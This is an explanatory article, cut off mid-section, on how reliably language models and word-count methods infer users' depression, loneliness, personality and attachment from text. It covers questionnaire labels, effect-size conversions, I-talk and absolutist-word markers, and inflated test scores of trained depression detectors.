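# How reliably language models infer users' psychological states from text, and whether it matters for safety

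## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

People's writing reflects their mood, their personality and the way they relate to others, and psychologists have tried for decades to infer these systematically from text. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this easier because a general-purpose model can infer a writer's state of mind with no special training. The companies that run assistants also hold long records of private conversations that could be used for this purpose. Accurate inferences could help identify a user in trouble, but they could also help someone exploit that user or expose a condition the user never chose to disclose. The importance of these possibilities depends partly on how accurate the inferences are, and accuracy needs a careful definition.

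Suppose a user types this (invented) message to an assistant:

> Third night up past two with this cover letter. It's never going to be good enough, but can you fix the second paragraph? My flatmate's away so there's nobody else to ask.

The writer says that they have been up late three nights running, that they expect the letter to fall short, and that they have nobody to ask. These are disclosures, and identifying them takes only ordinary reading comprehension. The writer does not say that they are depressed, prone to worry, lonely, or in need of reassurance from people close to them. Any of those would be a latent inference, a conclusion about the user that the text does not state. The same details could also have everyday explanations. The application may be due on Friday, the writer may work evenings, and many cheerful people expect their cover letters to fall short.

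The difference matters for interpreting test results, because a model can do well at "detecting depression" simply by finding the sentences in which people say they are depressed. Some tests try to prevent this. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an exercise in which a chatbot interviewed simulated users designed to avoid direct questions about their mental health. The chatbot was told to judge from the persona's "language, tone, and expressed thoughts". This is a fairly pure test of latent inference, but because the users were simulated, it provides little evidence of how well the method works on real people.

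An assistant can also move from inferring a user's state to asking about it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates active assessment, where a model questions someone, from passive assessment of text that the person wrote for some other purpose. Inferring distress from a plea for help with a cover letter is passive assessment. If the assistant replies by asking how the user has been lately, the user may tell it what it had only guessed.

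A state, such as low mood, changes over hours, days or weeks, while a trait, such as extraversion, is a lasting disposition. The cover-letter message would fit a bad week or a lifelong habit of self-criticism equally well. It is very hard to tell which from one message, without seeing what the same person writes a month later.

### Four targets and their questionnaires

Researchers usually check a model's guess against a self-report label, which is the person's score on a questionnaire.

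For depression, the questionnaire is often the PHQ-9. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested it on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. Respondents rate nine symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. The PHQ-8 omits the item on thoughts of death or self-harm. The cover-letter message touches on two of the nine symptoms, poor sleep and a sense of failure, but it covers only three nights of the two weeks that the PHQ-9 asks about.

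A PHQ-9 score of 10 is a screening cut-off, not a diagnosis. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* summarises a pooled analysis by Negeri and colleagues, in which this cut-off correctly identified 85% of the people whom interviewers diagnosed with major depression and correctly ruled out 85% of the others. A model that reproduced PHQ-9 labels perfectly would reproduce the cut-off's mistakes.

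The two-week window is also a problem when the text covers a longer period. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also completed the PHQ-8. Many of the histories spanned six months or more, but the label described only the two weeks before the survey. Someone who was miserable in January but had recovered by the time of the survey would be labelled not depressed, and that label would also apply to their January conversations.

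Personality research mostly uses the Big Five traits, which *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* describes as relatively stable and continuous. People are more or less extraverted, for example, with no cut-off for counting as an extravert. In that study, Facebook users rated between 20 and 100 statements about themselves on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared those ratings with computer predictions based on the users' likes and status updates. Another common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items, with eight to ten for each trait.

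Loneliness falls somewhere between state and trait. Its standard questionnaire, the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, measures it with deliberately indirect items such as "How often do you feel left out?" *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that men report less loneliness than women when the items use the word "lonely", but that the gap disappears or reverses when the items avoid the word. So even among questionnaires, what people will say outright differs from what their answers imply. The paper also cites an earlier analysis in which passing states accounted for about half the variation in single-question loneliness scores, compared with a quarter for a six-item scale.

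Attachment style describes how people behave in close relationships and has two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is insecurity about whether a partner will be available and responsive, and avoidance is discomfort with closeness. *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* used the 36-item Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire, on which people rate statements about their current relationship from 1 to 7. *The Theory of Relationship Sabotage* reports that a 12-item version includes the statement "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner". Because the statements are about partners, applying the answers to how someone treats a chatbot requires a further inference.

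The four targets also overlap. Mund and colleagues surveyed 697 German-speaking adults and found that scores on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale correlated .64 with a measure of depressiveness. A model that had learned to recognise only general unhappiness would still do fairly well on a test of detecting loneliness.

### Correlation, Cohen's d and AUC

The correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. A personality study might report the r between a model's estimates of users' extraversion and the users' own questionnaire scores.

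Studies that compare groups tend to report Cohen's d instead, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) within the groups. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more used words such as "I" and "my" 30.8 times per thousand words, against 25.3 for everyone else, a d of 0.29. The standard deviation was therefore about 19 words, more than three times the gap. If the counts were normally distributed, nearly four in ten people below the threshold would use more of these words than the average person at or above it.

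AUC also measures how well a model separates people with a condition from people without it. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best classifier that Sehgal and colleagues built from users' language reached 0.591.

AUC needs no cut-off, but anyone who wants to act on a score has to choose one, and then precision and recall come in. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have it. At its default cut-off the same classifier had a recall of .487 and a precision of .341, which works out at roughly 95 of the 195 higher-scoring participants found, along with some 184 people flagged wrongly. (Flagging at random would have given a precision of about .25 here, and lower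 still where the condition is rarer.)

Since one paper reports r, another d and a third AUC, it helps to convert between them:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula divides d by √2 because AUC depends on the difference in scores between two randomly drawn people, one from each group. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, that difference averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. For r = .40, d is .80/√.84, or 0.87. Dividing by √2 gives 0.62, and 73% of the bell curve lies below that point, so the AUC is .73.

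| r | Cohen's d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 0.20 | .56 |
| .13 | 0.26 | .57 |
| .30 | 0.63 | .67 |
| .40 | 0.87 | .73 |
| .60 | 1.50 | .86 |

A correlation of .30, which many psychologists would be pleased with, puts two people in the wrong order about a third of the time.

The table is only a rough guide, because converting r to d this way assumes two groups of equal size, and converting d to AUC assumes normal scores with equal spread, as Quantargo's *Convert Standardized Mean Difference to Common Language Effect Sizes* notes. Depression data violate all three assumptions. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, only 10% of the 44,503 participants had major depression. The PHQ-9 scores of participants with major depression were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6, while everyone else's had a standard deviation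 of 4 and clustered near zero.

When groups are unequal in size, r can badly understate a model's accuracy. A d of 0.87 corresponds to an r of .40 when half the sample has the condition, but to an r of only about .25 when one person in ten does, even though the model separates the groups equally well. For continuous traits, the table instead overstates accuracy. If guesses correlate .40 with a full range of extraversion scores, the AUC for telling which of two people is in the more extraverted half is about .68 rather than .73.

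### What an unreliable label costs

Questionnaire scores wobble. The same person, no happier or sadder than before, will give slightly different answers on another day, and no model can predict the wobble. Psychologists express a measure's steadiness as its reliability, from 0 to 1, and the effect on a correlation is simple:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

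*Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* reports a correlation of .84 between PHQ-9 scores taken 48 hours apart. If .84 is taken as the reliability of the PHQ-9 label, a model whose scores are perfectly repeatable and correlate .50 with people's real level of depressive symptoms would have an observed correlation of .50 × √(1 × .84), or .46, with the label. A model that measured the real level perfectly would have an observed correlation of .92.

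It is not obvious which reliability figure to use in the formula. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* reports a correlation of .74 between the scores of 54 patients who took the PHQ-9 twice, two weeks apart, which would lower the ceiling to .86. But depression can lift or deepen in two weeks, so the correlation is probably below 1 partly because some patients' depression really changed, and a measure of a state should detect such changes. Treating the whole shortfall as error would make the label look less reliable than it is.

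The formula can also be reversed to estimate what a correlation would be without random error in the questionnaires. Mund and colleagues asked friends, relatives and partners to rate 160 of their participants on the UCLA scale, and the averaged ratings correlated .61 with the participants' own. The internal consistency of the two sets of scores (another way of estimating reliability) was .94 and .93. Dividing .61 by √(.94 × .93) gives .65, so random error lowered the correlation only slightly.

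Noisy labels also lower measured accuracy only slightly for the ChatGPT histories. Assuming equal groups, an AUC of .591 converts to an r of about .16, and correcting for a label reliability of .84 adds less than .02. Noisy labels can explain why a very good model scores below perfect, but correcting for them doesn't make a weak model accurate.

Correcting an accuracy figure for random error in the label is fair, because it estimates how well the model tracks the psychological state itself. But also correcting for random error in the model's scores gives the accuracy of a more consistent model than the one actually in use. Neither correction accounts for systematic error. For example, if men consistently understate their loneliness, their answers can be perfectly repeatable and still too low.

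### How well people do it

A correlation of .30 or .40 is more meaningful when compared with the accuracy of human judges. That accuracy is usually measured by self–other agreement, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and someone else's ratings of them. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined 263 independent samples covering 44,178 people. Before any correction for unreliability, one friend's ratings correlated between .29 (agreeableness) and .40 (extraversion) with the person's own. The correlations were .37 to .48 for family members and .08 to .22 for strangers.

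Strangers were least accurate on emotional stability, the opposite pole of neuroticism and the Big Five trait closest to mood. Their accuracy was .08, compared with .33 for friends. Connelly and Ones explain such gaps with the psychologist David Funder's model, in which accurate judgement requires four stages. The trait must affect what the person does, and the judge must be in a position to see that behaviour, notice it, and draw the right conclusion from it. Strangers' judgements of worry and self-doubt often fail at the second stage, because people hide these feelings from them. An assistant has never met the user, but the user may tell it things they keep from colleagues.

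Text alone seems to give human judges little information about a person. Strangers who rated the same person from writing or electronic chat agreed with one another less than strangers who saw any other kind of evidence, with agreement of .09 for emotional stability and .23 for extraversion. However, those figures come from four small samples, and strangers' agreement with self-ratings hardly varied with the kind of evidence they saw.

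For loneliness, the human benchmark is somewhat higher, at least among people close to the person being rated. Mund and colleagues cite an earlier study of people with partners, in which agreement with self-ratings was .37 for friends, .43 for parents and .66 for partners. Their own figure of .61 is partly due to averaging several informants' ratings, which cancels out some individual biases. Papers should therefore say whether they compare a model's score with one friend's ratings or with a panel's.

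Self–other agreement also varies with nationality. Across 30 narrow personality traits, *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* found average agreement of .32 in a German sample and .47 in an Estonian one.

Matching a friend's .40 would not show that a model understands people as well as a friend does. Unlike a friend, a model can train on thousands of questionnaire scores, so it may learn how people fill in questionnaires, including how they tend to flatter themselves. Self-ratings can also be inaccurate. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. When a model and a user disagree about the user's conscientiousness, scoring against self-reports counts the model as wrong, even though the user will sometimes be mistaken.

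## Word counts as signs of depression

Long before language models, psychologists measured mood in text by counting words. Many use the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which compares every word in a text with a set of word lists and calculates the percentage that match each list. It has over 100 built-in lists, or "dictionaries", according to LIWC's *How It Works*. The lists overlap, so "celebrate" counts towards both positive emotion and achievement, and every anger word also counts as a negative emotion word.

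The last two sentences of the cover-letter message are short enough to count by hand:

> It's never going to be good enough, but can you fix the second paragraph? My flatmate's away so there's nobody else to ask.

There are 23 words, counting contractions such as "it's" as one word each. "My" is the only first-person singular pronoun, so the rate of I-talk (the use of "I", "me" and "my") is 1 in 23, or 4.3%. "Good" is the only positive emotion word, so positive emotion also scores 4.3%. No words are on the negative emotion list, so negative emotion scores 0%. The writer sounds discouraged, but the scores suggest mild cheerfulness because "good" counts as positive even with "never" before it.

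The program's makers call it "a relatively crude instrument". For example, it counts "mad" as an anger word, though the word can also express joy ("he's mad for her"). They argue that such errors matter less in longer texts, because a happy writer will usually use several positive words and few angry ones. They advise scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words. The flatmate example has just under 25, and changing "My flatmate's" to "The flatmate's" would cut its I-talk from 4.3% to zero.

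More text only reduces errors that cancel out. If depressed people are more likely than others to write "not good" or "never happy", counting "good" and "happy" as positive words will bias their scores however long the sample is. Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets* describes a tension between reliability and validity in automated methods like this. LIWC gives the same text the same score every time, but that doesn't show that the score measures what the word list is named after.

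### Why depressed people might say "I" more

The best-studied marker of depression is I-talk, the use of words like "I" and "me", which is usually explained by a theory of self-focused attention. *Me, myself, and I* (Brockmeyer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2015) traces the theory to the psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund, who proposed in 1972 that paying attention to yourself makes you compare how you are with how you would like to be. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier later described this as a loop in which a person notices a gap, acts to close it, checks their progress, and repeats this until the gap closes. If progress is too slow or the goal looks out of reach, the person continues to feel bad.

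Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg applied the idea to depression in 1987. Someone who has lost a parent or a partner may keep comparing their life with the one they want, even though they can't close the gap. Their attention stays on themselves, and they grow more self-critical as they fail to meet their own standards. Pyszczynski and Greenberg also proposed that such people focus on themselves after bad events but much less after good ones. If pronouns reflect attention, depressed people should use "I" more, especially when they write about something that went wrong.

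Some evidence suggests that pronouns reflect attention. Experimenters have seated people in front of a mirror to make them self-conscious, and used their pronouns to check that it worked. Brockmeyer and colleagues asked 29 healthy people about a sad memory and compared their I-talk with two kinds of rumination. I-talk correlated .47 with brooding, which means passively dwelling on how far one's life falls short, but only .11 with reflection, which means turning inward to solve a problem. This fits the theory, though 29 people is a very small sample.

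### How large the link is

*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations covering 3,758 people and found an average r of .13 (95% confidence interval .10 to .16). It included many unpublished results, which matters because journals tend to prefer positive findings, and this can make a weak effect look strong. Published and unpublished correlations did not differ reliably, and neither did those for men and women.

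Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues then pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019). They preregistered the analysis, committing to a plan in advance. They found a correlation of .10, with an interval from .07 to .13. Under the conversions given earlier, a correlation between .10 and .13 corresponds to an AUC of .56 or .57, not far above guessing.

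The large sample let Tackman and colleagues compare the link across contexts. They found it when people wrote or spoke about personal matters, their identity or whatever was passing through their minds, but not in impersonal tasks. The University of Arizona's *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* gives talking about a breakup as an example of a personal context and describing a picture as an example of an impersonal one. A request to fix a paragraph is probably closer to describing a picture. "I" and "me" were associated with depression but "my" was not, so the only first-person pronoun in the cover-letter example, "my", is uninformative.

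Their most important result concerns negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel bad that is close to the Big Five trait of neuroticism. It correlated with I-talk much as depression did. When the researchers held negative emotionality constant, the link between depression and I-talk shrank substantially. Holding depression constant did not similarly weaken the link between negative emotionality and I-talk. The simplest reading is that people prone to distress say "I" somewhat more, and depressed people do so mainly because many of them are prone to distress. Tackman concluded that I-talk "may not be very good at assessing depression in particular".

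A later meta-analysis, *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019), extended the question to emotion words. In Aaron Beck's theory, depressed people interpret themselves, the world and the future negatively, so they should use more negative words and fewer positive ones. The meta-analysis covered 28 papers and separately analysed studies that compared a depressed group with a healthy one and studies that correlated word use with the severity of symptoms, often among students.

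| Type of word | Depressed vs healthy groups (d) | Correlation with severity (r) |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.44 | .19 |
| Negative emotion | 0.72 | .12 |
| Positive emotion | −0.38 | −.21 |

The two columns roughly agree for pronouns, since a d of 0.44 converts to an r of about .21 with groups of equal size. They disagree for negative emotion words, where a d of 0.72 converts to an r of about .34, nearly three times the correlation with severity. Tølbøll suggests that one explanation is that comparing a clearly depressed group with a clearly healthy one should give a larger effect than comparing students with slightly different scores. But I would not put much weight on the 0.72, because it comes from only six studies and the smaller ones found larger effects, a typical sign that small studies without an effect went unpublished.

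Tølbøll's pronoun figures are also higher than those in the two larger analyses. Her 22 pronoun results cover 1,842 people, fewer than half as many as Edwards and Holtzman, and the paper appeared in a student linguistics journal. Her paper is a useful survey of the emotion-word studies, but .10 to .13 is the better estimate for pronouns.

### Small samples, and what people are writing about

An effect this weak is easy to miss or exaggerate. A study needs about 460 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .13 at the usual significance level. Many studies of language and depression have had fewer than 100.

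Brockmeyer and colleagues had people recall one of the saddest moments of their lives, in writing or in an interview, and correlated their I-talk with depressive symptoms in three samples. The correlation was .46 among 25 patients with anorexia, .58 among 29 healthy people, and −.03 among 59 patients with major depression, the people for whom a marker of depression would be most useful.

If the true correlation were .13 everywhere, about 95% of samples of 25 people would produce correlations between −.28 and .50. The results for the patients with anorexia and with depression both fall within the range that chance allows for samples of their size, so the depressed patients' result doesn't show that pronouns are useless. The healthy sample's .58 falls outside that range and, taken alone, would suggest that pronouns measure depression better than friends can judge someone's personality. But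 the p-value printed beside it, .013, fits a correlation of about .46 in a sample of 29, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

The differences might still be real. Brockmeyer and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: self-focus may contribute to mild and moderate symptoms but matter less in a full depressive episode, or depression questionnaires may distinguish poorly among people who all score high. I doubt the second explanation because the patients' depression scores varied more than three times as much as those of the healthy people, who averaged about 2 out of 63. All else being equal, this wider spread should have made the correlation easier to find in the patients.

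The correlations were weaker when people in the healthy and anorexia samples recalled a happy memory (.24 and .03), as the theory predicts. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, tested this in an experiment with 457 students. They randomly assigned each student to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of, while matching music played. Depressive symptoms correlated with I-talk at .15 in the sad stories and −.05 in the happy ones. The difference was only just significant (p = .037), but its direction matched the theory and the earlier study.

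In the same experiment, asking students for a sad story instead of a happy one changed their I-talk almost four times as much as a substantial difference in depressive symptoms did. First-person pronouns averaged 10.5% of the words in the sad stories and 8.3% in the happy ones. Within the sad stories, students one standard deviation higher in depressive symptoms used about 0.6 percentage points more, which is less than one extra "I" or "me" in a story of about 120 words.

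The link between depression and negative self-focused language may even depend on whom people are writing about. *Depressed Individuals Use Negative Self-Focused Language When Recalling Recent Interactions* (Nalabandian and Ireland, 2019) found the link when people recalled time with romantic partners but not with family or friends. Anyone who compares two users' pronoun rates without knowing what they were writing about is likely to be measuring differences in subject matter.

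### "Always" and "never"

A newer marker is the use of absolute words such as "always", "never", "totally" and "entire". The idea comes from cognitive therapy, where therapists often treat all-or-nothing thinking as a habit that keeps people depressed. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (*In an absolute state*, 2018) reasoned that people who think this way should use more of these words. They drew up a list, asked five clinical psychologists and linguists to judge it, and kept 19 words. They used LIWC to count those words in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums, subtracting common false positives such as "not completely" and "hello everyone".

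Absolutist words made up 0.97% of the text in the control forums, which included general discussion boards and forums for people with asthma, diabetes or cancer. They made up 1.45% in both the anxiety and depression forums and 1.80% in the forums about suicidal thoughts. The rate hardly differed between control forums, despite their very different subjects, so it seems to depend less on topic than I-talk does.

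The paper reports a d of 3.14 between depression forums and control forums, which would mean an AUC of about .99 and almost no overlap between the groups. But the averages differed by only 0.48 percentage points, and the standard deviations for individual members were 0.85 and 1.0 points, which gives a d of about 0.5 and an AUC of about .64. The larger figure appears to come from dividing the gap by the variation between whole forums, which is much smaller than the variation between people. Elsewhere, the paper reports a d of 0.37 for a gap of 0.34 points between recovery forums and control forums, which does match the variation between members. An effect of 0.5 is respectable for a list of 19 words but too small for diagnosis. In a 200-word post, it is the difference between about two such words and about three.

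Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone knew which forums people had chosen to post in, but nobody checked whether those people were depressed. Members of the recovery forums felt that they were no longer depressed and wrote very positive posts, yet absolutist words still made up 1.31% of their text. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that absolutist thinking may be a lasting vulnerability to depression, or a "scar" left by an episode. In both cases, a high count could reflect past or future depression as easily as current depression.

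The finding has held up reasonably well so far. In a doctoral thesis, *The impact of absolute thinking on wellbeing*, Al-Mosaiwi (2019) found the same basic association in French, Spanish, German and Russian. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, added diagnoses, which the forum study lacked. They interviewed 144 German speakers and formed three matched groups of 48. Over two weeks, participants recorded themselves up to three times a day, talking about how they felt and how they were coping. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the speech of people with major depression and 1.60% of the speech of people who had never been depressed (d ≈ 0.58). People with milder symptoms fell in between, at 2.03%, and did not differ reliably from either group.

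Bauer and colleagues also tested whether people's use of absolutist words rises and falls with their mood. When people used more of these words than usual in recordings with negative content, they rated their mood at that moment as less depressed, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Further analyses linked heavier use to slightly more depressed mood 12 to 24 hours later. The researchers propose that sweeping statements bring short-term relief but worsen mood later. That is possible, but they looked at the later ratings only after seeing the unexpected result. All these effects are also tiny, so the count has almost no value as a sign of how someone feels today. On an 11-point scale, one extra percentage point of absolutist words went with a depressed-mood rating 0.04 points lower at the time and 0.02 points higher two recordings later.

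Translation also caused a problem. The most frequent word on the German list, *ganz*, can mean "whole" but also "quite" or "rather", as in "quite good", so some of the speech counted as absolutist was hedging.

In the cover-letter example, "never" is the one word in 23 that is on the list. That makes 4.3%, which is more than twice the average for the forums about suicidal thoughts, but it is almost no evidence of depression.

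### Where word counts fail

Emotion words have been less dependable signs of depression than pronouns, even though a link between feeling sad and writing sad words is easier to explain. Tølbøll lists three studies that failed to find more negative words among depressed people. Tuck and colleagues found no reliable link between students' symptoms and their use of positive words in either happy or sad stories. Symptoms did correlate .17 with negative words in the sad stories, but the assigned topic had a much larger effect, with negative words rising from 0.8% of the text in happy stories to 3.8% in sad ones.

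A system that treats positive words as reassuring could also be most wrong about the people at greatest risk of suicide. In Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's data, negative emotion words were less common in the forums about suicidal thoughts than in the anxiety forums, and no more common than in the depression forums. Tølbøll cites research in which people used more positive words and fewer negative ones shortly before suicide, perhaps because they felt relieved to have reached a decision.

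Reading the whole passage works somewhat better than counting its words. Bauer and colleagues used a trained language model to classify each recording as positive, negative or neutral. On the same 11-point scale, speakers rated their own depressed mood about half a point higher when their recording was classified as negative than when it was classified as neutral. But these speakers were answering "How are you feeling at the moment?", so much of what the classifier picked up was people saying how they felt.

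*The story of “I” tracking*, a review by Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, reports that later studies with large samples found almost no correlation between I-talk and grandiose narcissism, the boastful and entitled kind. Small early studies had found a link, which fit the common assumption that people who constantly say "I" are self-important. The link between I-talk and depression has held up in similar tests, with a correlation of about 0.1.

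In *Notes from the Underground*, Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues examined which traits I-talk does reflect, using five studies with more than 3,300 participants in total. In their synthesis, I-talk correlated .15 with neuroticism, .14 with rumination, .12 with vulnerable narcissism (insecure, touchy self-absorption) and .10 with depression. Rumination partly accounted for the link with neuroticism, much as the self-focus theory would suggest. Because the correlations are so close together, an assistant cannot tell from a high rate of "I" whether a user is depressed, anxious by temperament or dwelling on an argument from last week.

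Frequent use of "I" is therefore a small but repeatable sign of general distress, at least in personal writing by the mostly American and German people researchers have studied. Even in such writing, it may not apply to everyone. Tuck and colleagues cite evidence that using "I" on social media is associated with depression in White users but not Black users. Absolutist words may provide additional information, and their use may differ more between depressed and healthy groups, but the evidence is newer and comes from far fewer people with a confirmed diagnosis.

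## Trained depression detectors and why their test scores mislead

Word counts barely separate depressed people from everyone else, but a trained model can combine thousands of weak signals. Researchers train such models on text from people whose depression they have measured in some other way, and often report that the models classify 80% or 90% of people correctly. Most of these scores are reported honestly, but the tests tend to be much easier than recognising depression in a stranger's ordinary writing.

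### From text to a score

To build a detector, researchers collect text, label each writer, turn the text into numbers, fit a model to those numbers, and test the model on people whose text wasn't used to fit it.

Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed 123 publications on trained depression detectors. The text came from clinical interviews, answers to open-ended questions, text messages and written therapy sessions. In 100 of the 129 results they collected, the label was either "depressed" or "not depressed". "Depressed" usually meant having a diagnosis or a questionnaire score above a cut-off, such as 10 on the PHQ-9.

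The simplest way to turn text into numbers is to count how often each word appears. The cover-letter message would become a list with a 1 for "never", a 1 for "good" and a 0 for each of the thousands of words it doesn't contain. LIWC's categories give a shorter list, but both methods count "good" without considering the words around it.

Embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word or passage. A program learns these lists from huge amounts of general text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. A detector trained on posts containing "miserable" can therefore respond to "wretched" even if that word wasn't in its training data. Older embeddings such as Word2Vec have one fixed list per word. Newer language models such as BERT adjust each word's list to the words around it, so "good" gets different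 numbers in "never going to be good" and "good news".

The fitting step finds a weight for each number. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model estimates the probability of depression as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a number from the text and each b is a weight. Fitting means choosing the weights that best reproduce the labels. With thousands of words and a hundred people, some weights will reflect coincidences. If three of the depressed participants happen to mention their dogs, "dog" will look like a symptom. This is why the test has to use different people. When the sample is small, researchers often use cross-validation: they split it into (say) ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

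Researchers can use a large language model without training it to detect depression. They give it the text and ask whether the writer is depressed, or ask about each symptom in turn.

### The headline results

*Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) pooled 15 models from 11 studies that used either clinicians' diagnoses or the PHQ-9 as labels. The average correlation was .605 (95% confidence interval .498 to .693), equivalent to an AUC of about .86 for groups of equal size. That is far better than pronoun counts. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from .14 (little better than guessing) to .85 (almost perfect).

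The correlation also obscures how some of the models performed. One of the 15 flagged 96% of the depressed patients but also 75% of those without depression. The reviewers calculated correlations from odds ratios, which gives this model an r of about .50, by convention a large effect.

Fisher and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of .80 across 43 studies and a pooled AUC of .79 across 14. Balanced accuracy, which they could calculate for 16 studies, was lower, at .71. It averages the share of depressed people the model flags and the share of other people it doesn't flag, so guessing scores .50 however rare depression is. Ordinary accuracy can be high just because depression is rare. One study in the review examined emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had depression, so a model that called nobody depressed would have been 97% accurate. The study's model was 92.5% accurate but found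 only 13% of the depressed patients, and its AUC was .54.

The AUC and the balanced accuracy agree. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, an AUC of .79 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about .72 at the best cut-off. These two figures summarize the published results better than the 80% does.

The reviews disagree about whether embeddings help. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of .741 for models that used them and .514 for models that used traditional features such as word counts. In Fisher and colleagues' review, word lists like LIWC's had the highest accuracy (.86, from only five studies), followed by older embeddings (.84) and models like BERT (.81). When Fisher and colleagues tested possible explanations for the variation between studies one at a time, only the source of the text reliably predicted accuracy, and it accounted for just 13.6% of that variation.

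The 2026 review's finding that embeddings score higher is based on five models, three of them from one Thai study. The reviewers treat those three as having separate groups of 80 participants, but Fisher and colleagues list the study as a single sample of 80. Four of the five models also used transcribed speech and clinicians' diagnoses, so the comparison can't show whether the embeddings, the speech or the diagnoses raised the scores.

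*Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, offers a fairer comparison because it tests each method on the same people. It reports that BERT's predictions of depression correlated .312 with the measured scores, against .283 for LIWC. Age and gender alone reached .253, and adding them to BERT raised its correlation only to .321. Better representations of the text seem to help, but by much less than you would expect from the gap between .741 and .514.

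### Choosing the best model

Both reviews used the best-performing model's result when a study reported several models for the same data. This inflates the average even if researchers report every result honestly. Suppose ten models would each classify 70% of people correctly in the long run, and researchers test each one on a different group of 100 people. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. Models tested on the same people tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

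Zhang and colleagues also dropped papers published before 2024 that had fewer citations than years since publication. They wanted to focus on work that other researchers had acknowledged, but papers with impressive results probably attract more citations. The rule removed only 68 of more than 3,000 records, so it matters less than the choice of the best model.

Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, examined 47 studies and found that about 17% had not adequately divided their data into parts for training, adjusting and testing the model. A model tested on people it was trained on can score well without having learned anything that applies to others.

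### Labels taken from the text itself

Diagnoses and questionnaires are expensive to collect, so many social media studies use weak labels. Researchers search for posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression last year" and label the people who wrote them as depressed, or they label everyone who posts in a depression forum as depressed. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) describes the validity of such methods as poor or unknown.

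Weak labels make the test easier because the label and the evidence both come from the person's posts. People who announce a diagnosis are likely to mention medication, therapists and bad days in their other posts, so a model can find them by recognising talk about depression. The comparison group will include depressed people who never mention their depression, and the test counts the model as correct when it misses them.

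*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested three common signals of this kind. The models did well on data labelled the same way as their training data but poorly on outside data.

Timing is also a problem, as it was for the ChatGPT histories. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers often apply a single self-disclosed diagnosis to posts written over a long and variable period. This makes the labels noisier, which probably lowers test scores, unlike the overlap between label and text, which raises them.

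Pooled results don't clearly show how label strictness affects test scores. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues) combined 36 social media studies, including some that used no questionnaire or diagnostic criteria, and found a correlation of .630, almost the same as the .605 from studies with stricter labels. But much of the text in the stricter studies comes from interviews about mental health, which is a different weakness.

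### Interviews that ask about symptoms

In Fisher and colleagues' review, accuracy was .84 for structured clinical interviews, .75 for answers to open-ended questions and .70 for conversations with therapists (from only two studies). The most obvious reason accuracy was highest for clinical interviews is that the interviewer asks people whether they are depressed.

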